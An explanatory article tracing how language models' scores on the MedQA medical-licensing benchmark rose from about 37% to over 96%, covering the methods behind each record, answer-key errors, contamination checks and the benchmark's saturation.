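# How AI models saturated MedQA, the medical-licensing benchmark

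## What is MedQA, and how did a language model first reach a passing score?

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams that doctors must pass to get a license. A group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released it in 2020 to test question-answering software. Within a few years, scores on its English part became the usual measure of medical knowledge in language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. The best score rose from 67.6% in December 2022 to 96.0% in late 2024. By then the leading models all scored so close to the maximum that researchers could no longer use the test to rank them, a condition called saturation.

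### The exam behind the questions

The English questions imitate the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which belongs to the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners. The exam has three parts, called Steps. According to USMLE's *Step exams*, Step 1 covers the basic medical sciences, with emphasis on the mechanisms of health, disease and treatment. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge covers what a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice, especially managing outpatients.

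Medical licensing exams are attractive tests for software. Each question has one accepted answer, so a computer can mark them without a doctor. The material takes people years to learn, and outsiders know roughly what a pass means. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), who introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, had a more technical motive. In most question-answering datasets of the time, the answer appeared almost word for word in a text that the software could look up. The datasets that did require reasoning covered only elementary or middle school science. Medical exam questions required both specialist facts and several steps of inference from them.

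### How Jin and colleagues built the dataset

The questions came from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and included real and mock exam questions. For the American part, Jin and colleagues scraped Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help students prepare for the USMLE. After removing duplicates, they had 61,097 questions, of which 34,251 were in simplified Chinese, 14,123 in traditional Chinese and 12,723 in English. Descriptions of MedQA often cite "over 60,000 questions", which is the total for all three languages.

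A "MedQA score" nearly always means the share of the 1,273 English test questions that a model answers correctly. Jin and colleagues randomly divided the questions in each language, with 80% for training, 10% for development (adjusting a system's settings) and 10% for the final test. In English, that made 10,178, 1,272 and 1,273 questions. Researchers still use the English test set. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 28 model configurations on the same 1,273 questions in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, and the best scored 96.86%.

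The American questions originally had five options. To stay within fair use under US copyright law, Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question and shuffled the rest, so the standard version has four options. A five-option version is also in use, and it is harder because a blind guess is right 20% of the time instead of 25%.

An invented question shows the form:

> A 61-year-old man comes to the clinic because of severe pain and swelling in his right big toe that began overnight. Six weeks ago he started a new medicine for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped crystals that are negatively birefringent under polarized light. Which of the following drugs most likely contributed to his condition?
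>
> (A) Amlodipine (B) Hydrochlorothiazide (C) Losartan (D) Lisinopril

A model gets only the case and the four options. The crystals show that the man has gout, but gout is not among the options, so the model must also connect gout with a drug that raises uric acid in the blood. Hydrochlorothiazide does this, so the answer is B. Almost all the American questions describe a patient in this way. Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of them and found 98 case descriptions, compared with 25 in the mainland Chinese sample and 31 in the Taiwanese one.

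A model earns a point for choosing the correct letter and nothing for any other, whatever explanation it gives. Each question is worth about 0.08 percentage points, and random guessing would get about 318 questions right, or 25%. Scoring follows the answer key even on questions where later reviewers found the key wrong.

### From 25% to about 50%

The first systems, built by Jin and colleagues, did little better than guessing. In each system, one component searched 18 English medical textbooks for relevant paragraphs, and another used them to choose an option. The best combination used BioBERT-Large, a language model with extra training on biomedical papers, and scored 36.7%. A keyword search with no neural network scored 36.1% by picking the option with the best-matching passages.

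Two medical experts found enough in the books to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions, so the problem was the search. When doctors inspected the top 25 paragraphs it returned for each of 100 questions, they found no useful evidence for 68. The search did especially badly on two-step questions. On the gout case, a search of this kind would tend to return pages about painful toes and crystals, and nothing on the side effects of blood pressure drugs. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for comparison because, they said, the best students get nearly full marks and the weakest fail.

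Over the next two years, progress came mostly from small models trained on biomedical text. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) lists scores of 38.1% for PubMedBERT, 45.1% for BioLinkBERT and 47.5% for DRAGON. The highest earlier score it lists is 50.3%, for PubMedGPT, which was trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers and had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, scored 44.4%, so size alone had not helped much up to that point.

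### What a pass mark means here

When people say that an AI "passed", they have in mind a score of about 60%. According to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, examinees typically must answer about that share of questions correctly to pass, though the exact share differs between Steps and between forms of the same Step. On Step 3, simulated cases count as well. The passing score is a minimum that most candidates meet. In 2025, 91% of examinees from US MD-granting schools passed Step 1, according to USMLE's *Performance data*.

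A MedQA percentage is not a USMLE result. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (2023), by Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues at the National Board of Medical Examiners, explains why. The real questions are secret, and none of the AI systems in the studies it reviewed had been given an actual exam. MedQA includes some sample items that the USMLE program has made public, but the vast majority of its questions come from exam-preparation sites. The exam's makers also control the difficulty of each form, and nobody has matched MedQA's difficulty to theirs, so a score of 60% on MedQA could be better or worse than a pass on the USMLE.

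An early test of the chatbot ChatGPT shows how much the source of the questions matters. Gilson and colleagues, in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (2023), gave it official free practice questions and questions from AMBOSS, one of the sites MedQA drew on. It scored 64.4% for Step 1 and 57.8% for Step 2 on the official questions, but 44% and 42% on the AMBOSS ones. This hints that MedQA may be harder than the real exam, though the missing fifth option would make it easier, and each AMBOSS set had only 100 questions. USMLE (2023) also pointed out that such studies leave out questions with pictures or heart sounds, as well as the computer simulations of clinical skills.

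The press mostly ignored these distinctions. In February 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues) reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the passing threshold on official sample questions for all three Steps. Yaneva and colleagues objected that the higher of the study's two sets of figures left out ChatGPT's "indeterminate" responses. Counting these as wrong, as the exam does with missing answers, gave scores of 36.1%, 56.9% and 54.9%. ChatGPT scored higher in Yaneva and colleagues' own three runs on the sample questions, between 58% and 72%, but it got 76 of the 377 questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

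### Flan-PaLM reaches 67.6%

In December 2022, Google reported the first MedQA score well above 60%. Singhal and colleagues combined seven datasets into a suite called MultiMedQA. Four are multiple choice: MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) and the medical and biological topics of MMLU, a broad academic test. The other three contain questions from the public that need written answers: LiveQA and MedicationQA, which already existed, and HealthSearchQA, a new collection of common health searches.

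The model was Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's general-purpose PaLM. Its makers had given PaLM instruction tuning, which is further training on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction. Singhal and colleagues first tried it with few-shot prompting. The prompt, the text that a model receives, opened with five solved questions and ended with the one to answer. The examples demonstrate the task, and the model's parameters do not change. This alone gave the following MedQA scores:

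| Parameters | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| 62 billion | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| 540 billion | 58.9% | 60.3% |

The smallest PaLM model scored close to chance. Most of the improvement from there came from making the model larger. Instruction tuning added almost ten points to the smallest model's score but only 1.4 to the largest's. The largest Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, had therefore reached the approximate pass mark before any more sophisticated prompting.

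The next attempt used chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Singhal and colleagues worked with clinicians to add step-by-step explanations to the solved examples, so that Flan-PaLM would write similar ones. They expected this to suit medical questions, but the MedQA score stayed at 60.3%, and the scores on MedMCQA and PubMedQA fell. To explain this, they suggested that many lines of reasoning can lead to an answer, and that a single sample may be a poor one.

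Self-consistency addresses that problem by having Flan-PaLM generate 11 separate chains of thought for each question, with some randomness in the wording, and taking the most frequent final answer. Suppose that on the gout question six chains ended in hydrochlorothiazide (B), three in losartan and two in lisinopril. The final answer would be B, even though five of the 11 chains were wrong. This method helps when correct chains agree and mistaken ones scatter across different answers, but not when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. It raised the MedQA score by 7.3 points to 67.6%, or roughly 93 more correct answers, but required generating 11 answers to each question. It helped less on MedMCQA, where the score rose only about a point over few-shot prompting, to 57.6%, and the PubMedQA score fell from 79.0% to 75.2%.

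The votes also indicated the model's confidence. Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 chains per question and withheld the answers on which the chains agreed least. When they withheld answers to 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

On the five-option version, Flan-PaLM scored 62.0%. Its lead over earlier work is less clear. Singhal and colleagues highlighted a 17.3-point margin over PubMedGPT. But Liévin and colleagues had also applied chain of thought to MedQA, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Yaneva and colleagues describe the Liévin result as more than six points below Flan-PaLM's. That suggests a score around 60%, which would make the jump less abrupt than it looked. Flan-PaLM may also have scored well because it had memorized test questions, since PaLM was trained on a great deal of web text. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and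 colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the paper, checked for this and found minimal overlap between the multiple-choice questions and the training data.

### Why the exam score was not enough, and Med-PaLM

Singhal and colleagues then collected written answers from Flan-PaLM and a panel of clinicians to 140 questions from the three consumer datasets, a task closer to what a member of the public might want. Nine other clinicians, in the United States, Britain and India, rated the answers without knowing where each came from.

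The raters found only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers. They judged 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers potentially harmful, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians'. Nearly half of the model's answers left out something important. Despite its record exam score, Flan-PaLM gave advice that clinics couldn't use, which led to Med-PaLM.

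Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with a small addition. Retraining all 540 billion parameters would have been very expensive and medical examples were scarce, so the team used a method they named instruction prompt tuning. A model converts the words of its prompt into lists of numbers. The team placed extra lists of numbers in front of the prompt and trained only those, leaving the model itself unchanged. Ordinary written instructions and examples came next. To create the training data, five clinicians wrote exemplary answers to sampled consumer questions and dropped the questions for which they could not produce one, which left 40 examples.

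The journal version gives these ratings, the last row from five lay people in India and the rest from the clinicians:

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Important information missing | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
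| Some correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on consensus and harm. On incorrect content it did slightly worse than Flan-PaLM, with about 26 faulty answers in 140, compared with two for the clinicians. Singhal and colleagues think that the tuning taught the model to write longer answers, which omitted less but had more room for error. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with the harm ratings, because if nearly a fifth of the answers contained something wrong or inappropriate, the raters must have judged most of those faults harmless. Only one person rated each answer, and Singhal and colleagues call the harm ratings subjective estimates, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians on incorrect content is not small.

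Flan-PaLM achieved the 67.6% score. Singhal and colleagues developed Med-PaLM to improve long answers, and had not yet studied in depth how the tuning affected multiple-choice accuracy. They concluded that Med-PaLM remained inferior to clinicians. They also thought multiple-choice questions were inherently easier than clinical work, where a doctor must first get the information from the patient. In a MedQA question, an expert has already gathered that information and written down the findings.

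## How did the best score rise from 67.6% to 96%?

In December 2022, Flan-PaLM answered about 861 of the 1,273 test questions correctly, and by November 2024 the best model answered about 1,222. Two groups set the records in between. Google trained its models further on medical questions. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI used OpenAI's general-purpose models without medical training, at first with elaborate prompting and in the end with almost none.

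### Med-PaLM 2 reaches 86.5%

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger base model, fine-tuning on medical data and a new way of combining answers.

The base model was PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on data from one field. The team fine-tuned PaLM 2 on training questions from five of the MultiMedQA datasets, including 10,178 from MedQA and 182,822 from MedMCQA. The three consumer datasets supplied only 64 examples, but the team sampled them so often that they made up a quarter of the training mixture.

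Given the same five solved examples in their prompts, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% and Flan-PaLM scored 60.3%. Neither score used voting, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it. The base model and the medical training both changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

Self-consistency, the vote over 11 chains of thought, raised the score to 83.7%. But the vote counts only each chain's final answer, not its reasoning. If only three of the 11 chains on the gout question mention that hydrochlorothiazide raises uric acid, and the other eight end with losartan, the result is losartan, even though the three chains contain the decisive fact.

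The team's new method, ensemble refinement, uses that reasoning. The model first writes 11 chains, as before. It then receives a new prompt containing the question and all 11 chains, and writes a fresh explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. The method took 44 generations per question, or about 56,000 for the whole test, and scored 85.4%.

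The record of 86.5% belongs to a different version of Med-PaLM 2, which the team fine-tuned only on MedQA's training questions.

Google also prepared the general version for questions from the public, and it wrote better long answers than Med-PaLM. In a blind comparison on 1,066 consumer questions, physicians more often preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, which had also been Med-PaLM's weakness. Length may have influenced the raters. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer length was 794 characters for the model and 337.5 for the physicians.

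### GPT-4 comes close without medical training

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Google announced Med-PaLM 2. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 with the simplest prompts they could in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. Each prompt contained the question and its options, either alone or after five solved questions picked at random. The model had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for a chain of thought, and there was no voting.

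GPT-4, which OpenAI had not specialized for medicine, scored 81.4% on MedQA with five examples in its prompt. This was almost 14 points above Flan-PaLM, which used 11 chains of thought per question.

GPT-4-base, an unreleased version from before OpenAI's further training for public use, did even better. Singhal and colleagues list its score as 86.1%, again with five examples and no voting. Med-PaLM 2 beat it by 0.4 points, or about five questions.

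### Medprompt passes 90%

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues reported GPT-4's results with a better prompting method, Medprompt, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Medprompt changes only the text the model receives and the way a program combines its answers, not the model's parameters.

In a one-time preparation step, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question in MedQA's training set. If the answer matches the answer key, the program stores the question with its chain of thought. Otherwise, it discards both. Some stored chains probably contain faulty reasoning, since faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer.

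Each test question then goes through these steps:

1. A small model converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The program picks the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings. It measures similarity between two lists *u* and *v* as *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
2. Those five questions, with the chains that GPT-4 wrote for them, go into the prompt as solved examples. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for the test question.
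3. The program repeats this five times with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most frequent answer.

For the gout question, the five examples might include other patients whose medicine caused their symptoms. Hydrochlorothiazide could be option B in one run and option D in the next. Language models sometimes choose an option because of its position, and shuffling the options keeps that bias from favoring the same answer every time.

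Medprompt scored 90.2%, the first MedQA result above 90%. It made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 and used five answers per question instead of 44. With 20 examples in the prompt and 11 answers per question, the score rose to 90.6%.

Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to see what each contributed. Chains of thought added 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. These figures are approximate because the techniques interact, so adding them in a different order would have given different numbers.

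Choosing similar examples probably mattered less than the other parts of the method. GPT-4 already scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, chains of thought it had written itself, and no vote. The full method added 3.3 points, about 2.2 of them from the vote. The source of the chains made a bigger difference. Replacing GPT-4's chains with ones that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 lowered the score from 86.9% to 83.8%. GPT-4's were longer and went through the reasoning in smaller steps.

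A team that keeps adjusting its prompts can end up with ones that work only on the questions it is looking at. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the others, so the adjustments had not inflated the score. On exams in other subjects, such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, Medprompt beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points, about as much as on the medical datasets.

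Medprompt's examples came from MedQA's training questions and depended on its answer key, so the method drew on some of the same exam material that Google had used for fine-tuning. Nori and colleagues present Medprompt as needing no medical expertise, which is true in the sense that no clinician wrote its prompts.

### Med-Gemini adds web search

Google retook the record in April 2024 with 91.1%. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model, for medicine.

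MedQA's training questions give the correct option but no explanation, so the team had the model write its own training material. The team started with a handful of expert demonstrations. For each training question, the model wrote one chain of thought with the help of web search results and one without. The team discarded the chains that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The improved model then wrote new chains, and the team repeated the process until the results stopped improving. This self-training added 3.2 points.

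During the test, Med-Gemini searched the web only when it was uncertain. It first wrote several chains of thought for a question. To measure how much their answers disagreed, a program calculated the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of chains that chose each option. The entropy is 0 if all the chains agree and 2 if they split evenly over four options. In the gout example, where 11 chains split six, three and two, it is about 1.4.

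If the model's answers disagreed less than a set threshold, it kept the majority answer. If they disagreed more, it wrote three search queries to help resolve the disagreement. On the gout question, it might look up which blood pressure drugs raise uric acid. The search results went into the prompt, and the model tried again, for up to four rounds. The score rose from 87.2% without search to 91.1% with it.

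Med-Gemini's lead over Medprompt was small. Saab and colleagues compared their result with the standard Medprompt score of 90.2%, a difference of 11 or 12 questions out of 1,273. The lead over the 90.6% version was about six questions. The standard error of a score near 90% on a test this size is about 0.8 points, so a lead this small does not show that Med-Gemini was the better system. Med-Gemini also had web access, which Medprompt did not.

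### o1-preview reaches 96.0%

The next gain was much larger. In November 2024, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported a record 96.0% for o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released that September. Some later accounts, including Stanford's, credit the score to o1 itself.

Earlier models needed a prompt to produce a chain of thought, but OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before every answer. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever leads to good results. Users see only the final response, not the reasoning.

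In the paper's main results table, o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt that had no solved examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.4% with the same kind of prompt. Nori and colleagues then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Instructions to reason step by step were unnecessary, and OpenAI advised against them. Five solved examples significantly lowered the MedQA score, which Nori and colleagues suggest may be because the examples confused the model. Another possible reason is that examples had helped GPT-4 mainly by showing it how to reason at length, which o1-preview already did.

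Voting over shuffled options still raised scores on every benchmark tested. More reasoning also helped. One prompt told o1-preview that the user was in an emergency and needed a quick answer, while another told it to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt led to longer reasoning and generally higher accuracy.

These gains were expensive. Nori and colleagues estimated what it cost to run all 1,273 questions at the prices of October 2024:

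| Set-up | Approximate score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with solved examples | 88% | $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview with five votes | 96% | $500 |

Each step added about 51 correct answers. The step from the first set-up to the second cost roughly 90 cents per additional correct answer, and the step to the third cost about $9 per additional answer. A single run of o1-preview should cost around a fifth of the $500 and score slightly lower than the vote.

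### Specialized training against general models

The main results, with Flan-PaLM for comparison, are:

| System | Date | Score | Method | Fine-tuned for medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | December 2022 | 67.6% | Vote over 11 chains of thought | Not specifically |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 81.4% | Five solved examples | No |
| Med-PaLM 2, general medical version | May 2023 | 85.4% | Ensemble refinement | Yes |
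| Med-PaLM 2, MedQA version | May 2023 | 86.5% | Fine-tuning on MedQA questions only | Yes |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | 90.2% | Similar examples, self-written chains, shuffled vote | No |
| Med-Gemini | April 2024 | 91.1% | Self-training, web search when uncertain | Yes |
| o1-preview | November 2024 | 96.0% | Reasoning trained into the model | No |

By late 2024, a general model with a plain prompt led the best model trained for medicine by almost five points. In 2022, after the success of the small biomedical models, it had been reasonable to expect that a model trained for medicine would do best.

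Medical training still helped. Self-training improved Med-Gemini by 3.2 points, and Nori and colleagues themselves thought that fine-tuning and better prompts might work well together. But the record scores came from different base models, which improved quickly. With no solved examples in the prompt, the score rose from 78.9% for GPT-4 to 84.4% for GPT-4o and 96.0% for o1-preview. A year spent adapting one model to medicine could add fewer points than switching to the next general model.

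More recent evidence supports this. Kang and Dulout (2026), in *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA*, describe a *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues that included MedQA among its tests. Two AI tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, did worse overall than three leading general models. Kang and Dulout's company sells a rival product, so it has an interest in that result, but the study came from NYU Langone Health.

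### How the AI Index reported the rise

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), announced that "highly knowledgeable medical AI has arrived". It cited Medprompt's score of 90.2%, which was 22.6 points above Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. The report also stated that performance had "nearly tripled" since the benchmark's introduction, but 90.2% is about two and a half times the 36.7% that Jin and colleagues reported for their best system.

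A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave the new record as 96.0%, up 5.8 points from the best score of 2023 and 28.4 points from late 2022. The 28.4-point gain is again measured from Flan-PaLM. The 5.8-point gain is measured from Medprompt because Med-Gemini's score dates from 2024. The gain over Med-Gemini, the previous record holder, was 4.9 points. The report's chart includes Med-Gemini's 91.1%, labeled "intensive fine-tuning", next to the 96.0%, labeled "no fine-tuning".

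The 2025 edition also warned that MedQA might be approaching saturation and that researchers needed harder evaluations. It stated that o1 was about 1.5 times as expensive as GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, but Nori and colleagues, whose data it used, wrote that o1-preview was both cheaper and more accurate than that combination. The two statements may refer to different ways of running o1-preview.

### Vals AI archives the test

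Vals AI, a company that tests language models, kept a public ranking of 95 model configurations. Vals AI's *MedQA* gives these scores as of April 16, 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1 | 96.52% |
| GPT 5.1 | 96.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.37% |
| GPT 5 | 96.32% |
| GPT 5.4 | 96.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 95.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 95.41% |

The oldest model in this table has the highest score, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores below the version it replaced. The top nine models are within half a point of each other, or ten questions on this test. Differences that small are almost no evidence of which model knows more medicine.

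These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier records. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, so at least 727 of them come from outside the usual test set. It lists o1-preview at 93.01%, three points below the score that Nori and colleagues reported for the same model. That gap is larger than the differences between the top 13 models on the list. The choice of questions and the prompts could both have contributed to it.

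Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models, saying that performance has saturated, with "almost all recently released models scoring over 95%". But only 13 configurations on its own list are above 95%, while GPT 5.2 has 94.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 92.06%. MedQA could still be used to distinguish weaker models from stronger ones, but not to rank the leaders.

Top-scoring models kept getting cheaper after the scores leveled off. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to o1 and $60 per million that o1 generated. It charged $0.25 and $2 for GPT 5 Mini, which scored 96.06%.

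In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues reported a score of 96.86% on the standard 1,273 questions, higher than any of the records above. That is 11 more correct answers than o1-preview gave two years earlier.

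## What did scores near the ceiling show, and what did they leave open?

### The margin of error

A model would score slightly differently on another 1,273 questions of the same kind. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

At a score of 90% on 1,273 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,273), or about 1.6 percentage points (21 questions). At 96%, it is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,273), or about 1.1 points (14 questions).

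Med-Gemini's lead over Medprompt was 0.9 points, or about 11 questions. Both systems answered the same test, so the comparison depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Medprompt made about 125 mistakes and Med-Gemini about 113. For the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, both would have to have missed at least 100 of the same questions, which is a lot of overlap for two different models. o1-preview's lead over Med-Gemini was 4.9 points, or about 62 questions. That is five standard errors even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate tests, so luck does not explain it.

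### Errors in the answer key

The formula assumes that the answer key is right. Google's Med-Gemini team checked this by having at least three US physicians review each question in the test set. The physicians answered the question, judged the official answer and noted whether anything was missing, such as a figure or a lab result. To allow for disagreement, the team repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's reviewers, and excluded a question when all three members of a committee agreed that it was missing information or that its official answer was wrong.

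| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Probably wrong answer in the key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one defensible answer | 0.7% | 9 |

The faulty questions make up 7.4% of the test. Excluding them raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%. When a majority vote of the committee was enough to exclude a question, the team dropped up to 20.6% of the test and the score reached 92.9%.

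The first increase is surprisingly small. It means that only about 16 of Med-Gemini's 113 mistakes were on the faulty questions, and that it gave the official answer to most of the faulty questions. These must include at least 20 or so of the 37 questions on which the physicians thought the official answer was wrong. The physicians may have been mistaken about some of these. Med-Gemini may also have learned how the question writers think, since its training questions came from the same exam-preparation sites, or it could have seen some of the answers before.

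A doctor who agreed with the reviewers on everything would be marked wrong on the 37 questions with wrong answers in the key and score about 97%. o1-preview's 96.0% and the 96.86% that Freyer and colleagues reported are already close to that. Beyond this point, a model can raise its score by matching the key's mistakes as well as by knowing more medicine.

### OpenEvidence's perfect scores

OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, nevertheless announced a score of 100% on the USMLE in August 2025, up from about 90% two years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. The company also published its AI's explanation of every answer on what it called an official USMLE. Since the live exam is secret, this was presumably official practice material. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel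 Nadler, told Fierce Healthcare that a USMLE score was not the best way to evaluate the product for clinical use.

The product scored lower in an outside test. For *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues typed 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions into OpenEvidence's website in September 2025. It got 89.6% right. This does not refute the company's claim, because the questions were different and the website may not have been running the same model.

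In the summer of 2026, the company claimed that its new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA itself. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

That is only about half the number of questions in the standard test set. If they were a random half of that set with the original answer key, about 19 of the official answers would be wrong, and Darwin would have had to choose the wrong answer each time to get a perfect score. The set probably left out many faulty questions or used a corrected key. The rivals' scores fit this explanation, since all three were above 99%, while the best score in Freyer and colleagues' test of the full set was below 97%. A perfect score on a cleaned set is still an achievement, but it does not show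 a four-point improvement over o1-preview's 96.0%.

Darwin's perfect score also doesn't show that it never makes mistakes on such questions. A model that is right 99.8% of the time would have about a one in four chance of answering all 660 correctly. Claude Fable 5 missed only two questions, so the gap between the two models could easily be luck.

OpenEvidence itself cautioned that the models worked alone, whereas doctors use such tools to help them make their own decisions. The company considers an answer good if it helps a physician decide better. Only partners and researchers can use Darwin, which limits who can check the result.

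### Evidence that the gains were real

MedQA's questions and answers have been public since 2020, so a model could score well by reproducing answers from its training data, a problem called contamination.

Singhal and colleagues at Google had access to the text used to train PaLM 2, the model underlying Med-PaLM 2, and searched it for each test question. They counted a match if the whole question appeared, or any run of 512 characters from it. Only 12 of the 1,273 questions matched, far too few to explain Med-PaLM 2's 19-point gain over Flan-PaLM. But this kind of search misses paraphrased questions and web pages that discuss the same case in other words.

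Nori and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had memorized test questions, using a method that doesn't require access to the training data. They gave the model the first part of a question and compared its continuation with the real one. GPT-4 could not closely reproduce the official USMLE practice questions, although it did so for some questions from a well-known reading test. This method detects word-for-word memory, but a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question. The questions that Nori and colleagues held back while developing Medprompt don't rule out memorization either, because they were also public.

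An exam held after a model's training data ends is a better check. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview 275 questions from one such exam, Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024. They left the questions in Japanese and removed those with images or several correct answers. o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4o scored 92.7%. Human candidates typically need about 80% to pass.

On MedQA, o1-preview's error rate was 4.0%, 74% lower than GPT-4o's 15.6%. On the Japanese exam, its error rate was 1.8%, 75% lower than GPT-4o's 7.3%. If o1-preview had improved on MedQA mainly by memorizing it, the improvement should have been much smaller on the Japanese exam, whose questions did not exist when its training data ended.

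Results on the official American practice questions were less clear. In the same paper, o1-preview beat GPT-4o on five of six sets, but by only 1.6 to 4.9 points. On the sixth, a self-assessment for Step 3, GPT-4 scored 81.3%, GPT-4o 80.6% and o1-preview 80.7%, so neither newer model improved on GPT-4. Contamination of MedQA could produce this pattern, but so could questions that refer to pictures, which stay hard for any model that receives only the text.

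### General models against clinical tools

The final version of Vishwanath and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, allows a rough check of whether models that do well on MedQA also give doctors better answers. The team used 500 MedQA questions, 500 tasks from HealthBench (a test that grades written answers against physicians' criteria) and 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health had put to its own GPT system. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and each answer received three ratings.

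Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise online, gives these results:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
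| Google Search AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The three general models beat the two clinical tools on every test, so the two groups ranked in the same order on MedQA as in the physicians' ratings. But MedQA scores were a poor guide to the size of the differences in those ratings. Gemini beat Claude by 7.2 points on MedQA and by 0.10 on the physicians' scale. Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 points on MedQA, or three questions out of 500, and by 0.28 on the physicians' scale.

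The physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety between the systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

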